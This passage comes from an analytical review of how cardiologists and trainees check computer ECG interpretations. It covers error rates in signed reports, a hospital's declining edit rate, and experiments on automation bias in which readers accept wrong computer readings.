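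Five of the 12 Swedish patients on blood thinners later got a correct diagnosis, either at a follow-up visit or from the regional clinic that supervises such treatment. The researchers report no correction for the other seven. Lindow and colleagues note that a diagnosis tends to "stick" to a patient and can affect later care, so harm may appear years after a study ends. For instance, one doctor might accept a false diagnosis without treating it, and a later doctor might prescribe blood thinners because the diagnosis is in the record.

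Like the Swedish study, the 2004 study left out patients whose atrial fibrillation the software missed, so neither can be used to estimate the harm from missed cases. In the Bae study, the software missed atrial fibrillation on 119 of the 959 ECGs that showed it, or 12%. Smith and colleagues found a similar rate when blinded experts read a separate random set of 1,473 ECGs. Atrial fibrillation was present on 39, and the conventional program detected 87% of those cases and missed about five.

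### Errors that remain in signed reports

The four counts above cover one or two rhythms, but overreading cardiologists have to check every statement on an ECG. *An artificial intelligence–enabled ECG algorithm for comprehensive ECG interpretation* (Kashou, Mulpuru and colleagues, 2021) compared three interpretations of each of 500 random Mayo Clinic ECGs recorded between 2007 and 2017. The first was the reading from conventional software. The second was the report a cardiologist had signed at the time, after seeing that reading and with access to the patient's clinical information. The third came from a new neural network, with no human review.

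All three interpretations were identical on 205 of the 500 ECGs, and the researchers counted these as ideal without having anyone check them. For the other 295, three electrophysiologists, cardiologists who specialize in heart rhythm, independently graded each interpretation without knowing where it came from. The grades were ideal, acceptable with minor changes, or unacceptable because of errors that needed revision. The table gives the share of all 500 that each electrophysiologist found unacceptable.

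| Interpretation | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional software | 14.4% | 16.6% | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Neural network, unreviewed | 7.0% | 12.2% | 5.4% | 8.2% |
| Cardiologist's signed report | 4.6% | 10.6% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

The average of 6.0% amounts to 30 in 500 signed reports. All three judges found the fewest unacceptable interpretations among the signed reports and the most among the conventional computer readings, so the cardiologists' review probably removed more errors than it added. Based on the averages, review cut unacceptable interpretations by 56%, but the reduction ranged from 36% according to the second judge to 70% according to the third. The second judge also rated the signed reports as ideal about as often as the computer readings (65.2% against 65.0%).

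That 56% cut in errors is a net figure, so the share of the software's errors that the cardiologists corrected depends on how many correct readings they made wrong. If they made none wrong, they corrected 56%. If they made 3% of the correct readings wrong, as the physicians in the Smith study did for atrial fibrillation, they must have corrected about 75%, and nearly half of the errors in the signed reports would be their own. The published percentages are not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. Kashou and colleagues suggest that overreaders let computer errors into final reports, perhaps because of heavy workloads and fatigue, but they did not trace individual errors from the printout to the signed report.

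"Unacceptable" also covers a wide range of mistakes, so the 6.0% is not a rate of dangerous errors. One of the researchers' examples is a report of "bundle branch block" on an ECG that shows a right bundle branch block, which is a vague description of a real finding. The judges had no clinical information either, so they may have marked down some statements that the original cardiologist had good reason to make. They agreed less about the signed reports than about anything else. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on whether an interpretation was acceptable was 0.224 for signed reports and 0.497 for the conventional software. Scores like these tend to fall when almost everything passes, but the judges' individual totals also varied widely, from 14 unacceptable reports to 53.

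The neural network did almost as well without review as the conventional software did with it. The gap between 8.2% and 6.0% is about 11 ECGs in 500, and the difference in the judges' overall scores was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Smith and colleagues found a similar result for atrial fibrillation. Their network was right on 91.2% of ECGs, compared with 90.0% for the conventional program and physician together. Neither study tested doctors overreading the network's answers, which Kashou and colleagues proposed as the next step. Kashou's team developed the network it was testing, and the Mayo Clinic and several of its researchers had filed or planned patents on ECG software.

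The 205 matching ECGs may include undetected errors that matter most for judging the overread. If the conventional software made a mistake and the cardiologist signed it unchanged, those two interpretations matched. The neural network was not fully independent of them because it was trained on nearly 2.5 million Mayo Clinic ECGs with interpretations by cardiologists who had started from the same software's readings. The researchers acknowledge that these interpretations contain errors. The network could therefore have learned a mistake that cardiologists often failed to correct, and all three interpretations would then agree on it. If 5% of the 205 contained such a mistake, the share of signed reports needing revision would rise from 6% to about 8%, and the reduction in errors from review would fall from 56% to about 48%.

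## What do readers change in routine reports, and what does a falling edit rate mean?

At Cedars-Sinai, doctors edited 31.3% of the sampled reports overall, but the edit rate fell from 42.2% in 2011 and 2012 to 18.4% in 2023. This decline could mean that the software had improved or that doctors had stopped checking. Chiu and colleagues, who published the figures in November 2025, favor the first explanation, but their study had no reference standard and so cannot establish which is right.

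### Which reports the study counted

The researchers drew 10,000 ECGs at random from each of the eight busiest physicians. Those 80,000 make up half the sample of 159,630. The other 96 physicians supplied the rest, and the median physician in the study contributed only 177.

The 31.3% is therefore not the hospital's own edit rate, which would weight each doctor by the number of ECGs they had read. The eight busiest doctors would then count for much more than half. Leaving out the doctors who changed nearly everything also lowers the figure.

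The sample is uneven over time as well. About 57% of the ECGs come from three years (2011, 2012 and 2023). Only 9,600 come from 2015 and 2016 together, although the hospital recorded an average of 59,000 a year over the whole period. With so few, one busy doctor's 10,000 ECGs could greatly affect the edit rate for those two years.

Even a reworded sentence counted as an edit, so many of the edits may have been minor. Kashou and colleagues report that Mayo Clinic judges, grading the same GE program, 12SL, called 13.5% of its readings unacceptable and found that another 22.7% needed only minor changes. The judges would therefore have edited about 36% of the readings, but more than three-fifths of those edits would have made little clinical difference. If the same was true at Cedars-Sinai, most of the edits there concerned wording or detail.

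Doctors edited reports slightly more often when the ECG was recorded outside normal hours (32.0%, against 30.4%) or at a weekend (32.7%, against 30.9% on weekdays). Edited ECGs had a faster average heart rate, 86 beats a minute compared with 80, and slightly wider QRS complexes. In a sample this large, even small differences like these are statistically significant.

### What doctors deleted and added

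To see what readers changed, the researchers checked whether each of 69 terms, such as "sinus rhythm" and "anterior infarct" (a heart attack in the front wall), appeared before and after review. They sorted the terms into nine categories. A report that lost two terms from the same category counts twice in this table.

| Category of term | Deleted | Added | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischemia (poor blood supply) and heart attack | 7,290 | 869 | −6,421 |
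| Abnormal rhythms | 4,971 | 6,589 | +1,618 |
| Measurements and patterns | 3,979 | 4,721 | +742 |
| Conduction disorders | 3,972 | 2,183 | −1,789 |
| Premature beats | 2,522 | 1,158 | −1,364 |
| Thickened or enlarged chambers | 1,696 | 1,446 | −250 |
| Sinus rhythm | 1,245 | 1,619 | +374 |
| Specific disease patterns | 682 | 69 | −613 |
| Pacemakers | 659 | 2,195 | +1,536 |
| All 69 terms | 27,016 | 20,849 | −6,167 |

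Doctors deleted more terms than they added overall, but only because of the ischemia category. In the other eight categories combined, they added 19,980 terms and deleted 19,726, so an overread does more than remove false alarms.

Doctors deleted eight ischemia terms for every one they added. Of the 14 terms in this category, "inferior infarct" (a heart attack in the lower wall, 1,925 deletions) and "anterior infarct" (1,371) account for almost half of the deletions. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the software reports such findings too readily. That is plausible, but doctors can also delete true findings. The low number of additions also does not show that the software rarely misses heart attacks, because doctors may have missed them too.

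The pattern was reversed for pacemakers. A pacemaker is an implanted device that triggers heartbeats with brief electrical pulses. The software has to detect these pulses before it can interpret the rest of the ECG. Doctors added "electronic ventricular pacemaker" to 1,826 reports. They deleted "suspect unspecified pacemaker failure" from 139 of the 154 edited reports that contained it, and "atrial tracking ventricular paced rhythm" from 116 of 126. Some of these edits may only change the wording. A doctor who replaces "atrial tracking ventricular paced rhythm" with "electronic ventricular pacemaker" has chosen a more general description of a paced heart, which the study counts as one deletion and one addition.

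Such replacements also make it hard to tell how many reports had a diagnosis changed. If a doctor changes "atrial fibrillation" to "sinus rhythm", one correction produces two entries in the table. The table has 47,865 entries, but 49,889 reports were edited, so at least 2,024 of them had no change to any of the 69 terms. The true number is probably much higher.

The term doctors added most often was "prolonged QT interval", in 2,565 reports. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the software under-detects this condition. But an added finding may also be wrong, sometimes because of the software's own error. The software measures the QT interval and corrects it for heart rate (the QTc), and it sometimes reports a long QTc without stating that the QT interval is prolonged. A doctor who notices the long QTc may add the missing statement even if the measurement is wrong.

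*Prevalence and predictors of false positive QTc prolongation by the automated measurement* (Alqarawi and Allwaim, 2024) tested those numbers on 567 ECGs from a Riyadh hospital that used the same program. The program's QTc was long on 78 ECGs, but a physician measuring by hand confirmed only 25 (32%). A doctor who trusts the program's number could therefore add a false positive to the report. The Riyadh physician used a method that tends to give shorter intervals than the program's, so another method might have confirmed more of the 78. Even so, some of the 2,565 additions that the Cedars-Sinai study counted as edits may have been errors inherited from the program.

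The study's percentages for individual terms are also easy to misread because they cover only the reports that doctors edited. For "sinus rhythm", for example, the study lists 25,363 reports with the term and 24,526 without it, which add up to 49,889, the number of edited reports. The percentages leave out the 109,741 reports that doctors signed unchanged, in which they kept every infarct statement. According to the abstract, 44.6% of automated reports with "anterior infarct" and 32.0% of those with "inferior infarct" "required removals". If the unchanged reports mentioned each term as often as the edited ones did, doctors deleted "anterior infarct" about 14% of the time and "inferior infarct" about 10%.

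### Why the edit rate fell

Chiu and colleagues favor better software as the explanation for the falling edit rate, because doctors changed fewer of the readings from newer versions of the program. The table shows the edit rate for each period and the share of ECGs that each version read.

| Period | ECGs in sample | Edit rate | Versions 16–21 | Version 22 | Version 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
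| 2011/12 | 49,185 | 42.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2013/14 | 13,110 | 30.9% | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| 2015/16 | 9,600 | 47.6% | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| 2017/18 | 10,838 | 39.4% | 28% | 72% | 0% |
| 2019/20 | 11,973 | 21.7% | 21% | 65% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 23,343 | 25.6% | 0% | 49% | 51% |
| 2023 | 41,572 | 18.4% | 0% | 2% | 98% |

The program changed over these years. GE Healthcare's *Marquette™ 12SL™ ECG Analysis Program Physician’s Guide* (2019) lists better detection of weak pacemaker pulses in 2010 and new criteria for a thickened left ventricle in 2014 and 2017. Improvements like these could well have left doctors with fewer errors to correct.

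But newer versions read most of the later ECGs, so comparing versions largely means comparing years, and anything else that changed at the hospital would also show up as a difference between versions. The edit rate also doesn't follow the software closely. It rose by almost 17 percentage points between 2013/14 and 2015/16, when version 22 went from reading 44% of the ECGs to 88%. It then fell in 2017/18, even though older versions read a larger share of the ECGs than before. It rose again in 2021/22, as version 23 was spreading.

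Version 22 allows a stronger test because it read most of the ECGs in both 2015/16 and 2019/20. The study does not report version 22's edit rate for each period, but the totals limit what it could have been. In 2015/16 doctors edited about 4,567 reports, and other versions read only 1,111 of that period's ECGs. Even if doctors edited all 1,111 of those readings, they must have edited at least 41% of version 22's. In 2019/20 they edited about 2,600 reports. Even if all of those came from version 22, doctors edited at most 33% of its 7,784 readings. Version 22's edit rate therefore fell by at least seven percentage points, and probably by more.

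A new version cannot explain that part of the decline. The hospital's settings might explain a little of it, because changing them can change the text that the same version prints. For instance, GE's guide describes a line for critical results that a hospital can switch on or off and that becomes part of the reading.

A change in which doctors did the reading could have had a much larger effect. Suppose the software stays the same, one doctor always edits 50% of reports, and another always edits 15%. If the first reads 80% of the ECGs in the early years and 10% in the later ones, the overall edit rate falls from 43% to 18.5%, almost exactly the decline at Cedars-Sinai. Edit rates there ranged from 24.7% to 41.5% across groups of doctors with different amounts of experience. The eight busiest doctors also deleted pacemaker terms more often than their colleagues (76.0% against 51.3%). Chiu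 and colleagues acknowledge that they could not account for physician turnover or changes in the hospital's practices.

The sampling could add to this effect. The researchers took 10,000 ECGs from each of the eight busiest doctors, regardless of when they had worked at the hospital. If a doctor who edited heavily had retired early in the study period, for example, all of that doctor's ECGs would come from the early years and raise the edit rate for those years.

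The mix of patients also affects the edit rate, because doctors have little reason to edit a normal ECG. In *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG*, a study of emergency patients, cardiologists disagreed with 74 of the 2,275 readings (3.3%) that 12SL had labeled normal or otherwise normal. If doctors edited 3.3% of normal readings and 50% of all others, an increase in the share of normal readings from 30% to 50% would lower the edit rate from 36% to 27%. At Cedars-Sinai, edit rates were similar on general wards (32.1%) and in intensive care (33.8%), so a shift of ECGs between those two settings would have made little difference, but the mix of patients could still have changed within each setting.

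The remaining explanation is that doctors checked less carefully. Signing a reading unchanged takes no typing, and a doctor with a long queue may let a doubtful statement stand. The study has no evidence for or against this, because it did not measure how long doctors spent on each ECG or test whether the reports they left unchanged were right.

Some of the decline may also come from changes in what the software prints. GE Healthcare says it has withdrawn some statements that older versions could print, including some about pacemakers. Withdrawing a statement that doctors usually deleted lowers the edit rate. This is an improvement if the statement was usually false, but in any cases where it was true, the software now misses the finding and a doctor has to notice it without a prompt.

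### How to find the cause

The most useful evidence would come from the reports that doctors did not change. Researchers could randomly sample these reports from each period and have experts reread the tracings without seeing the computer reading, the signed report or the date. The same experts should read every period, so that researchers don't mistake a change in the experts' standards for a change in the hospital's.

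The possible explanations predict very different error rates in unchanged reports. Suppose that in 2011/12 the software needed correcting on 50 of every 100 ECGs, and doctors corrected 42 of them. If the software then improved and the doctors stayed just as careful, about 4% of the unchanged reports in 2023 would contain an error. If the software did not improve and the doctors corrected fewer of its mistakes, the figure would be about 39%. The true figure could lie anywhere in between. The study need not be very large, since about 450 unchanged reports from each of two periods would give researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 10%.

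Experts would also need to reread a sample of the edited reports to find out how many edits corrected an error, how many introduced one and how many only changed the wording. Together, the two samples would give the correction rate for each period and so show directly whether doctors were catching a smaller share of the software's mistakes.

Researchers could measure the software's contribution separately by running old tracings through a new version. *The Danish Nationwide Electrocardiogram (ECG) Cohort* describes a research archive where old tracings were rerun through version 23 of 12SL so that every ECG would have readings from the same program. Researchers could do the same with the 2011/12 tracings from Cedars-Sinai and have the blinded experts grade the old and new readings side by side. If version 23 made far fewer mistakes, better software would explain at least part of the decline.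 Comparing the new readings with the reports doctors signed in 2011/12 would be less reliable, because those doctors had seen the old version's readings.

The hospital could check whether the mix of readers had changed by calculating each doctor's edit rate for each year, which requires no rereading. If individual doctors' rates stayed level while the overall rate fell, the decline came from a change in which doctors were reading. If most doctors' rates fell while they were using the same version on similar patients, reduced scrutiny would be a more likely explanation, though a new house style could also lower their rates.

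Cedars-Sinai is a single hospital with one brand of software, so its trend may not be typical. In *Beyond Machine Interpretation*, Kwak, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained new software on a larger archive of more than two million ECGs, each with both a machine reading and an expert's overread. An archive like this could show whether edit rates have fallen elsewhere, but experts would still have to reread a sample of the tracings to find out why.

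## What happens in experiments when readers see a wrong computer reading?

Doctors who see a wrong computer reading make the same error more often than doctors who read the same ECG without it. In the experiment that measured this most directly, medical residents accepted about two-thirds of the wrong readings, but they would have made about half of those errors without the computer. They gained more from the computer's correct readings than they lost from its wrong ones.

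### How much of the agreement does the printout cause?

That experiment is the 2003 randomized trial by Tsai and colleagues described earlier. In it, 30 internal medicine residents read 23 ECGs, and the researchers counted how many findings they got right.

| Findings | Correct without the computer reading | Correct with it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 48.9% | 55.4% | +6.5 |
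| Where the computer was right | 53.1% | 68.1% | +15.0 |
| Where the computer was wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% | −8.4 |

The fall in the last row was not statistically significant (p = 0.131). If wrong readings had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one experiment in eight.

The researchers also counted how often the residents agreed with the computer when it was wrong, and the difference was much larger. Residents who saw the wrong reading agreed with it 67.7% of the time, while those who did not see it reached the same wrong answer 34.6% of the time.

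These two figures imply that, for every 100 wrong readings, about 35 of the 68 inherited errors (51%) are shared and the other 33 (49%) are induced.

The split between shared and induced errors depends on which ECGs the researchers chose, and with only 23 in the experiment, a few could shift it considerably. When the software misreads an ECG with misleading features, many doctors would make the same mistake unaided, so most of the inherited errors will be shared. When it prints a wrong diagnosis on a clear ECG, few doctors would make that mistake on their own, so nearly all the inherited errors will be induced.

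The residents accepted 68% of the wrong readings, so they corrected at most 32%, well below the 53% to 92% corrected in the four field studies of atrial fibrillation. Doctors in those studies could examine the patient, record another ECG or ask a colleague, and the experiment covered findings besides atrial fibrillation.

The figures for accuracy (48.3%) and agreement with a wrong reading (67.7%) add up to 116%, so they cannot be shares of the same set of answers. This may be because an ECG can show several findings, so a resident could accept a false statement and still read the rest correctly. That would also explain why accuracy fell by only 8 points while agreement rose by 33.

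### When does the help outweigh the harm?

The residents' accuracy figures can be used to estimate how unreliable software must be before doctors would do better without it. Let *w* be the share of the computer's findings that are wrong. Seeing the reading adds 15.0 points to the residents' accuracy on the right findings and takes 8.4 points from their accuracy on the wrong ones:

average gain = 15.0(1 − *w*) − 8.4*w*

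On these estimates, the printout helps residents on average until about 64% of its findings are wrong (*w* = 15.0 ÷ 23.4).

Real software is more accurate than that. At the 9% error rate that Lindow and colleagues found in Swedish primary care, the average gain would be about 13 points. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, the software misinterpreted 208 of 527 ECGs (39.5%). Even at that rate, the gain would be about 6 points, and probably more, because an ECG with one wrong finding and several right ones may count as misinterpreted.

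The break-even point is a rough estimate. With a p-value of 0.131, the true effect of a wrong reading could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about 3. A loss of 19 points would lower the break-even point from 64% to 44%. Keeping the original estimate but treating each induced error as twice as bad as failing to gain a correct finding would lower it to 47%. Using the 33-point rise in agreement as the measure of harm would lower it to 31%, although this compares a count of agreements with a count of correct findings.

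The calculation also applies only to readers with as much room to improve as these residents, who read about half the findings correctly on their own. Correct computer readings can add at most 5 points to the accuracy of a doctor who already reads 95% correctly. If wrong computer readings lowered that doctor's accuracy by the same 8.4 points, the break-even point would be no higher than 37%.

Readers can benefit on average from the computer reading and still be a poor check on it. At an error rate of 9%, the residents would gain about 13 points from the printout while accepting two-thirds of its mistakes. A hospital could therefore have good reason to show its doctors the computer reading, even if it has little reason to count on them to correct it.

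### One suggested diagnosis or four?

Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, ran a much larger experiment at the University Hospital Brno in the Czech Republic. Thirty junior doctors read the same 100 ECGs three times, producing 9,000 interpretations. Fifteen were training in cardiology and the other 15 in fields such as oncology and gastroenterology. The ECGs covered normal tracings and common abnormalities, and 23 showed life-threatening conditions. Three experienced cardiologists agreed on the right diagnosis for each ECG.

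The researchers removed the software's own output from the ECGs and varied what the fellows saw in its place:

- In phase 1, the fellows saw no suggested diagnosis and wrote their own.
- In phase 2, they saw one suggestion for each ECG, deliberately wrong half the time, and could confirm it or write something else.
- In phase 3, they saw four suggestions, exactly one of which was right, and had to choose between them.

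Half of the fellows did phase 2 before phase 1, so practice should have affected those two phases about equally. Everyone did phase 3 last. The phases were four weeks apart, and nobody received feedback until the end.

When the single suggestion was right, the cardiology fellows agreed with it 89.6% of the time and the others 87.5%. When it was wrong, the fellows agreed 30.7% of the time and the others 42.3%. The difference between the groups on wrong suggestions was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

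Both groups accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than the residents in the 2003 trial, perhaps partly because the Brno researchers invented the mistakes. Software tends to go wrong on ECGs where the wrong answer looks plausible, but a false diagnosis that a researcher attaches to a clear tracing may be easy to reject. The Brno results do not divide the fellows' agreement into shared and induced errors, which would require counting how often each fellow's unaided diagnosis in phase 1 matched the wrong suggestion in phase 2.

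#### What the odds ratios mean

The researchers summarized their results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct interpretation are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a doctor who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3. The highest ratio in the study, 10.87, is the fellows' odds when the suggestion was right divided by their odds when it was wrong. It does not measure how much a right suggestion helped compared with working unaided.

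Dividing each published ratio by 1.40, the ratio for no suggestion, gives the comparison with unaided reading. The last column shows what the resulting ratios would mean for doctors who are right half the time on their own.

| What the fellows saw | Odds ratio against a wrong suggestion | Odds ratio against no suggestion | Accuracy if unaided accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong suggestion | 1 | 0.71 | 42% |
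| No suggestion | 1.40 | 1 | 50% |
| Four suggestions, one right | 4.43 | 3.16 | 76% |
| One right suggestion | 10.87 | 7.76 | 89% |

The estimated harm is the same as in the 2003 trial, where the fall in residents' accuracy from 56.7% to 48.3% also gives an odds ratio of 0.71. The agreement is probably partly luck, because the 2003 figure is so uncertain, but it suggests that a wrong reading typically lowers junior doctors' accuracy by something like 8 percentage points.

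A right suggestion multiplied the Brno fellows' estimated odds by nearly 8, while a right computer reading multiplied the residents' by about 1.9. With the accuracies in the table, the break-even point for the fellows would be about 82%. Scoring may explain some of the difference between the two estimates, because a suggestion in Brno gave the answer to the whole ECG, while Tsai and colleagues scored individual findings.

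#### Do four suggestions work better?

The fellows did better in phase 3, with four suggestions, than in phase 2, with one. Novotny and colleagues conclude that software should offer several diagnoses, because a doctor who has to choose among them is less likely to fix on the first. The experiment does not establish this, for three reasons.

Phase 3 always came last, so the fellows had already seen every ECG twice. The researchers acknowledge that some "self-training" may have occurred, although the gaps between phases and the lack of feedback should have limited it.

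The correct diagnosis was also always among the four listed. A fellow who could rule out two had a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and one who guessed at random had a 25% chance. Real software that lists four diagnoses will sometimes omit the correct one, and a doctor who trusts the list may then not consider any others.

Finally, the single suggestion was wrong half the time, which made it look worse than it would in practice. At that error rate, doctors are right on about 65% of ECGs, compared with 76% when they see four suggestions. Using the accuracies in the table, we estimate that they would be right on about 84% if the single suggestion were wrong only 10% of the time. One suggestion would do better than four whenever it was wrong less than about 27% of the time, even though the list of four always contains the answer.

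A fairer test would show one group of doctors the software's top diagnosis and another group its top four. It would use ECGs the doctors had not seen before and keep the cases where all four diagnoses are wrong.

#### A second analysis of the same readings

Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed the same 9,000 interpretations in *Automation bias in medicine*, so their results are not independent evidence, although the two papers are easy to mistake for separate experiments.

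They report that a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 43.20% among cardiology fellows and by 58.95% among the others. These figures are too large to be the drop from reading the ECGs unaided. The odds ratio between no suggestion and a wrong one was 1.40, which limits the gap to about 8 percentage points and the relative fall to 29%, whatever the starting accuracy. The model also adjusts for experience and confidence, but those adjustments are too small to explain the discrepancy.

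The drop in accuracy is almost certainly measured from the fellows' accuracy when the computer's suggestion was correct. The cardiology fellows agreed with roughly 90% of correct suggestions. If they were also right on about 90% of those ECGs, their accuracy with wrong suggestions was 51% (if the drop is relative) or 46% (if it is in percentage points). The same calculation gives 36% or 29% for the other fellows.

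In the table above, the fellows' accuracy is 47 points lower with a wrong suggestion than with a right one. Most of that gap, about 39 points, is the benefit of a right suggestion over reading the ECG unaided, and only about 8 points are harm from a wrong one.

These estimates also suggest that rejecting a wrong suggestion often did not lead to the right diagnosis. The cardiology fellows rejected 69% of the wrong suggestions but correctly diagnosed only about half of the ECGs that came with one, so on roughly one in five they replaced the wrong suggestion with a different mistake. A hospital that counted every rejected suggestion as a correction would overestimate how often its reviewers fixed errors.

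The fellows' confidence did little to identify their mistakes. They rated their confidence in each interpretation from 1 to 10, and these ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy even when they worked unaided (0.21, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one). With a wrong suggestion, the correlation fell to 0.12 for cardiology fellows and 0.15 for the others. Bond and colleagues also trained a program to predict whether an interpretation was right from the doctor's confidence, age, experience and specialty. Its predictions were correct 64.67% of the time, less than 7 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. A department could not rely on doctors' stated confidence to decide which reports need a second look.

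### Can a wrong reading affect treatment without changing the diagnosis?

The experiments above scored what doctors wrote about the ECG. In the trial by Southern and Arnsten described earlier, a false statement of acute ischemia made residents more likely to recommend a procedure to restore blood flow (30% versus 10%), but did not significantly affect how they read the ECG.

*The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* reports an experiment with 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine. At teaching conferences, the residents heard a short case presentation and took a handout from a concealed stack. All the handouts showed the same ECG, but some also included a false computer interpretation. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly 16 residents recommended the procedure in one group and 5 in the other.

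The residents' interpretations did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.62), but this is weak evidence that the statement had no effect. With about 50 residents in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 or even 15 points. It would probably have missed a loss of accuracy as large as the 8 points in the 2003 trial.

The effect on treatment remained among residents who had themselves read the ECG as diagnostic of ischemia. Of these, 54% recommended the procedure when the printout agreed with them, compared with 25% of those with no printout (p = 0.048). The printout may have served as a second opinion, making them more willing to act on their own conclusion.

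A few residents may have recommended the procedure without seeing ischemia on the ECG. Among residents with no printout, 10% recommended it, including 25% of those who saw ischemia, so at most 40% can have seen ischemia. If the share was also 40% among residents given the false statement, those who saw ischemia account for only about 22 of the 30 percentage points. The other 8 points would be about four people, too few for a firm conclusion.

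The residents were also advising on a hypothetical patient. In practice, a resident who recommends such a procedure usually has to persuade a senior colleague, who may read the ECG again.

### What do average gains leave out?

Several other experiments measured how much doctors benefit from seeing the computer's reading. Most found that it makes doctors faster and more accurate on average, but a large average gain can hide many errors caused by the computer's reading.

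Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, gave 40 primary care doctors around Minneapolis and St. Paul ten short case descriptions, based on real patient visits, each with an ECG. A random half of the doctors also received the computer's reports. These doctors agreed more often with the patients' actual diagnoses, especially in two cases where the report named an uncommon condition, but they were also more likely to agree with the report when it was wrong. They spent 15 seconds (25%) less on each ECG.

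For *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making* (1997), Brailer, Kroch and Pauly showed 22 cardiologists both ECGs in each of 40 clinically similar pairs, one with the computer's reading and one without. With the computer's reading, the cardiologists took 28% less time and agreed more closely with an expert standard, and they did not report more false positives. The benefit was greatest on ECGs with many unambiguous diagnoses.

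This experiment is the most relevant to overreading because the readers were specialists. But Brailer and colleagues report overall effects, and a stable false-positive rate does not rule out induced errors, because the printout might have prevented some false positives and induced an equal number of others. It could also have led the cardiologists to miss findings that it omitted, while helping them notice a larger number that it included.

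Doctors can also fail to benefit from a computer reading that is nearly always right. In a 2001 trial, *Do computer generated ECG reports improve interpretation*, ten junior doctors in emergency medicine each read 25 ECGs with the software's report and 25 without. The software made major errors on only 2 of 50 ECGs. The doctors made major errors on 18.4% of ECGs with the report and 22.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

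Few of these errors can have come from the computer. The doctors made 46 major errors in 250 readings with the report. If the two ECGs that the software got badly wrong turned up as often as the others, only about 10 of those readings had a report with a major error, so the doctors made at least about 36 of their errors when the report had none. If they had copied the software every time, they would have made about 10 major errors.

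Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) found the same reluctance in *Tell Me or Show Me*, even though the advice was always correct. They showed physicians at a German university hospital some ECGs with the correct diagnosis and some with no diagnosis, and told them that the advice came from a very good but imperfect algorithm. The average score rose from 56% without the diagnosis to 80% with it, so the physicians still lost a fifth of the marks even when given the answer. The study was small, with usable scores from 21 physicians on nine ECGs, and some of the lost marks were for answers that were partly right.

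In an overread, rejecting right advice can raise *s*, the share of right readings that the reviewer makes wrong. The Brno fellows declined 10% to 13% of right suggestions. If overreaders did the same with software that is right 90% of the time, they would make about 100 right readings wrong in every 1,000, as many as the software got wrong. Experienced overreaders presumably make far fewer of these errors. In the study by Smith and colleagues, physicians changed about 3% of right readings for atrial fibrillation.

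The largest experiment is also one of the hardest to interpret. In *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*, Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023) tested 892 people, including residents, cardiology fellows, nurses and medical students. Everyone read 30 ECGs, each with a short clinical statement, and then read the same 30 in a new order with the computer's report. Accuracy rose by 15.1 points, and the time per ECG fell by 52 seconds. Every professional group improved, with gains ranging from 10.9 points among cardiology fellows to 19.9 among medical students.

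Participants always read the ECGs unaided first, so they had already read every ECG when they saw the reports. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from a second look, and much of the time saved may come from recognizing the tracing. A control group that read the ECGs twice without reports would have shown how large these effects were. The published averages also combine results for right and wrong reports. With this many participants, separating those results could give a much better estimate of induced errors than the 2003 trial did, if enough of the 30 reports were wrong.

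### How do laboratory conditions affect the results?

The advice in these experiments is often much less reliable than ordinary software. Half of the single suggestions in Brno were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a simulated test with mammograms in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong.

The total number of induced errors depends greatly on how often the software is wrong. In the 2003 trial, wrong computer readings induced about 33 errors per 100. At that rate, software that is wrong half the time would induce 165 errors in 1,000 readings, while software that is wrong 9% of the time would induce 30.

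A high error rate could also make doctors more careful with each wrong reading, because noticing several absurd suggestions in one sitting gives them reason to distrust the rest. Doctors whose software is usually right have less reason to check it, so the experiments may underestimate how often doctors in hospitals accept a given mistake. The researchers in the mammogram test tried to build trust by making the first 10 suggestions correct. But even if greater trust raised the number of induced errors from 33 to 50 for every 100 wrong readings, software that is wrong 9% of the time would induce 45 errors in 1,000 readings, far below 165.

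Using real software errors avoids the problem of implausible advice but creates another. In *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), Avidan, Weizman and colleagues showed 196 Israeli primary care doctors 40 single-lead ECGs recorded with an Apple Watch. Twenty showed atrial fibrillation and 20 showed normal rhythm, and the watch had misread half of each group. The doctors saw the watch's reading with every ECG. When that reading was wrong, their odds of misreading the rhythm were 32.3 times as high for atrial fibrillation, and 16.5 times as high for normal rhythm, as when it was right.

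These ratios probably overstate the watch's influence. The recordings that the software misread were probably harder for doctors too, for example because of interference or extra beats. No doctor read them without seeing the software's verdict, so there is no way to tell which errors the verdict caused and which the doctors would have made anyway.

The doctors also overruled the watch more often than one might infer from the ratios. They correctly identified 74.2% of the recordings with atrial fibrillation. Even if they got all 10 recordings that the watch had labeled correctly right, they must have identified atrial fibrillation in at least 48% of those where the watch had missed it. By the same calculation for normal rhythm, they rejected at least 50% of the false alarms. This is close to the 53% of false readings that the Swedish primary care doctors corrected.

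The doctors who failed to give the right answer did not always accept the watch's answer. Doctors called 13.2% of the normal recordings atrial fibrillation, so they accepted at most 26% of the false alarms. In the other cases they missed, they named a different rhythm or said they would consult a colleague. The researchers did not count consulting a colleague as a correct answer, but in a clinic the colleague could correct the error.

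Readers in experiments also usually know less about the patient. The Brno fellows saw only the tracing and the suggestion, with no medical history. In this they were more like an overreading cardiologist who has never met the patient than like the ordering doctor.

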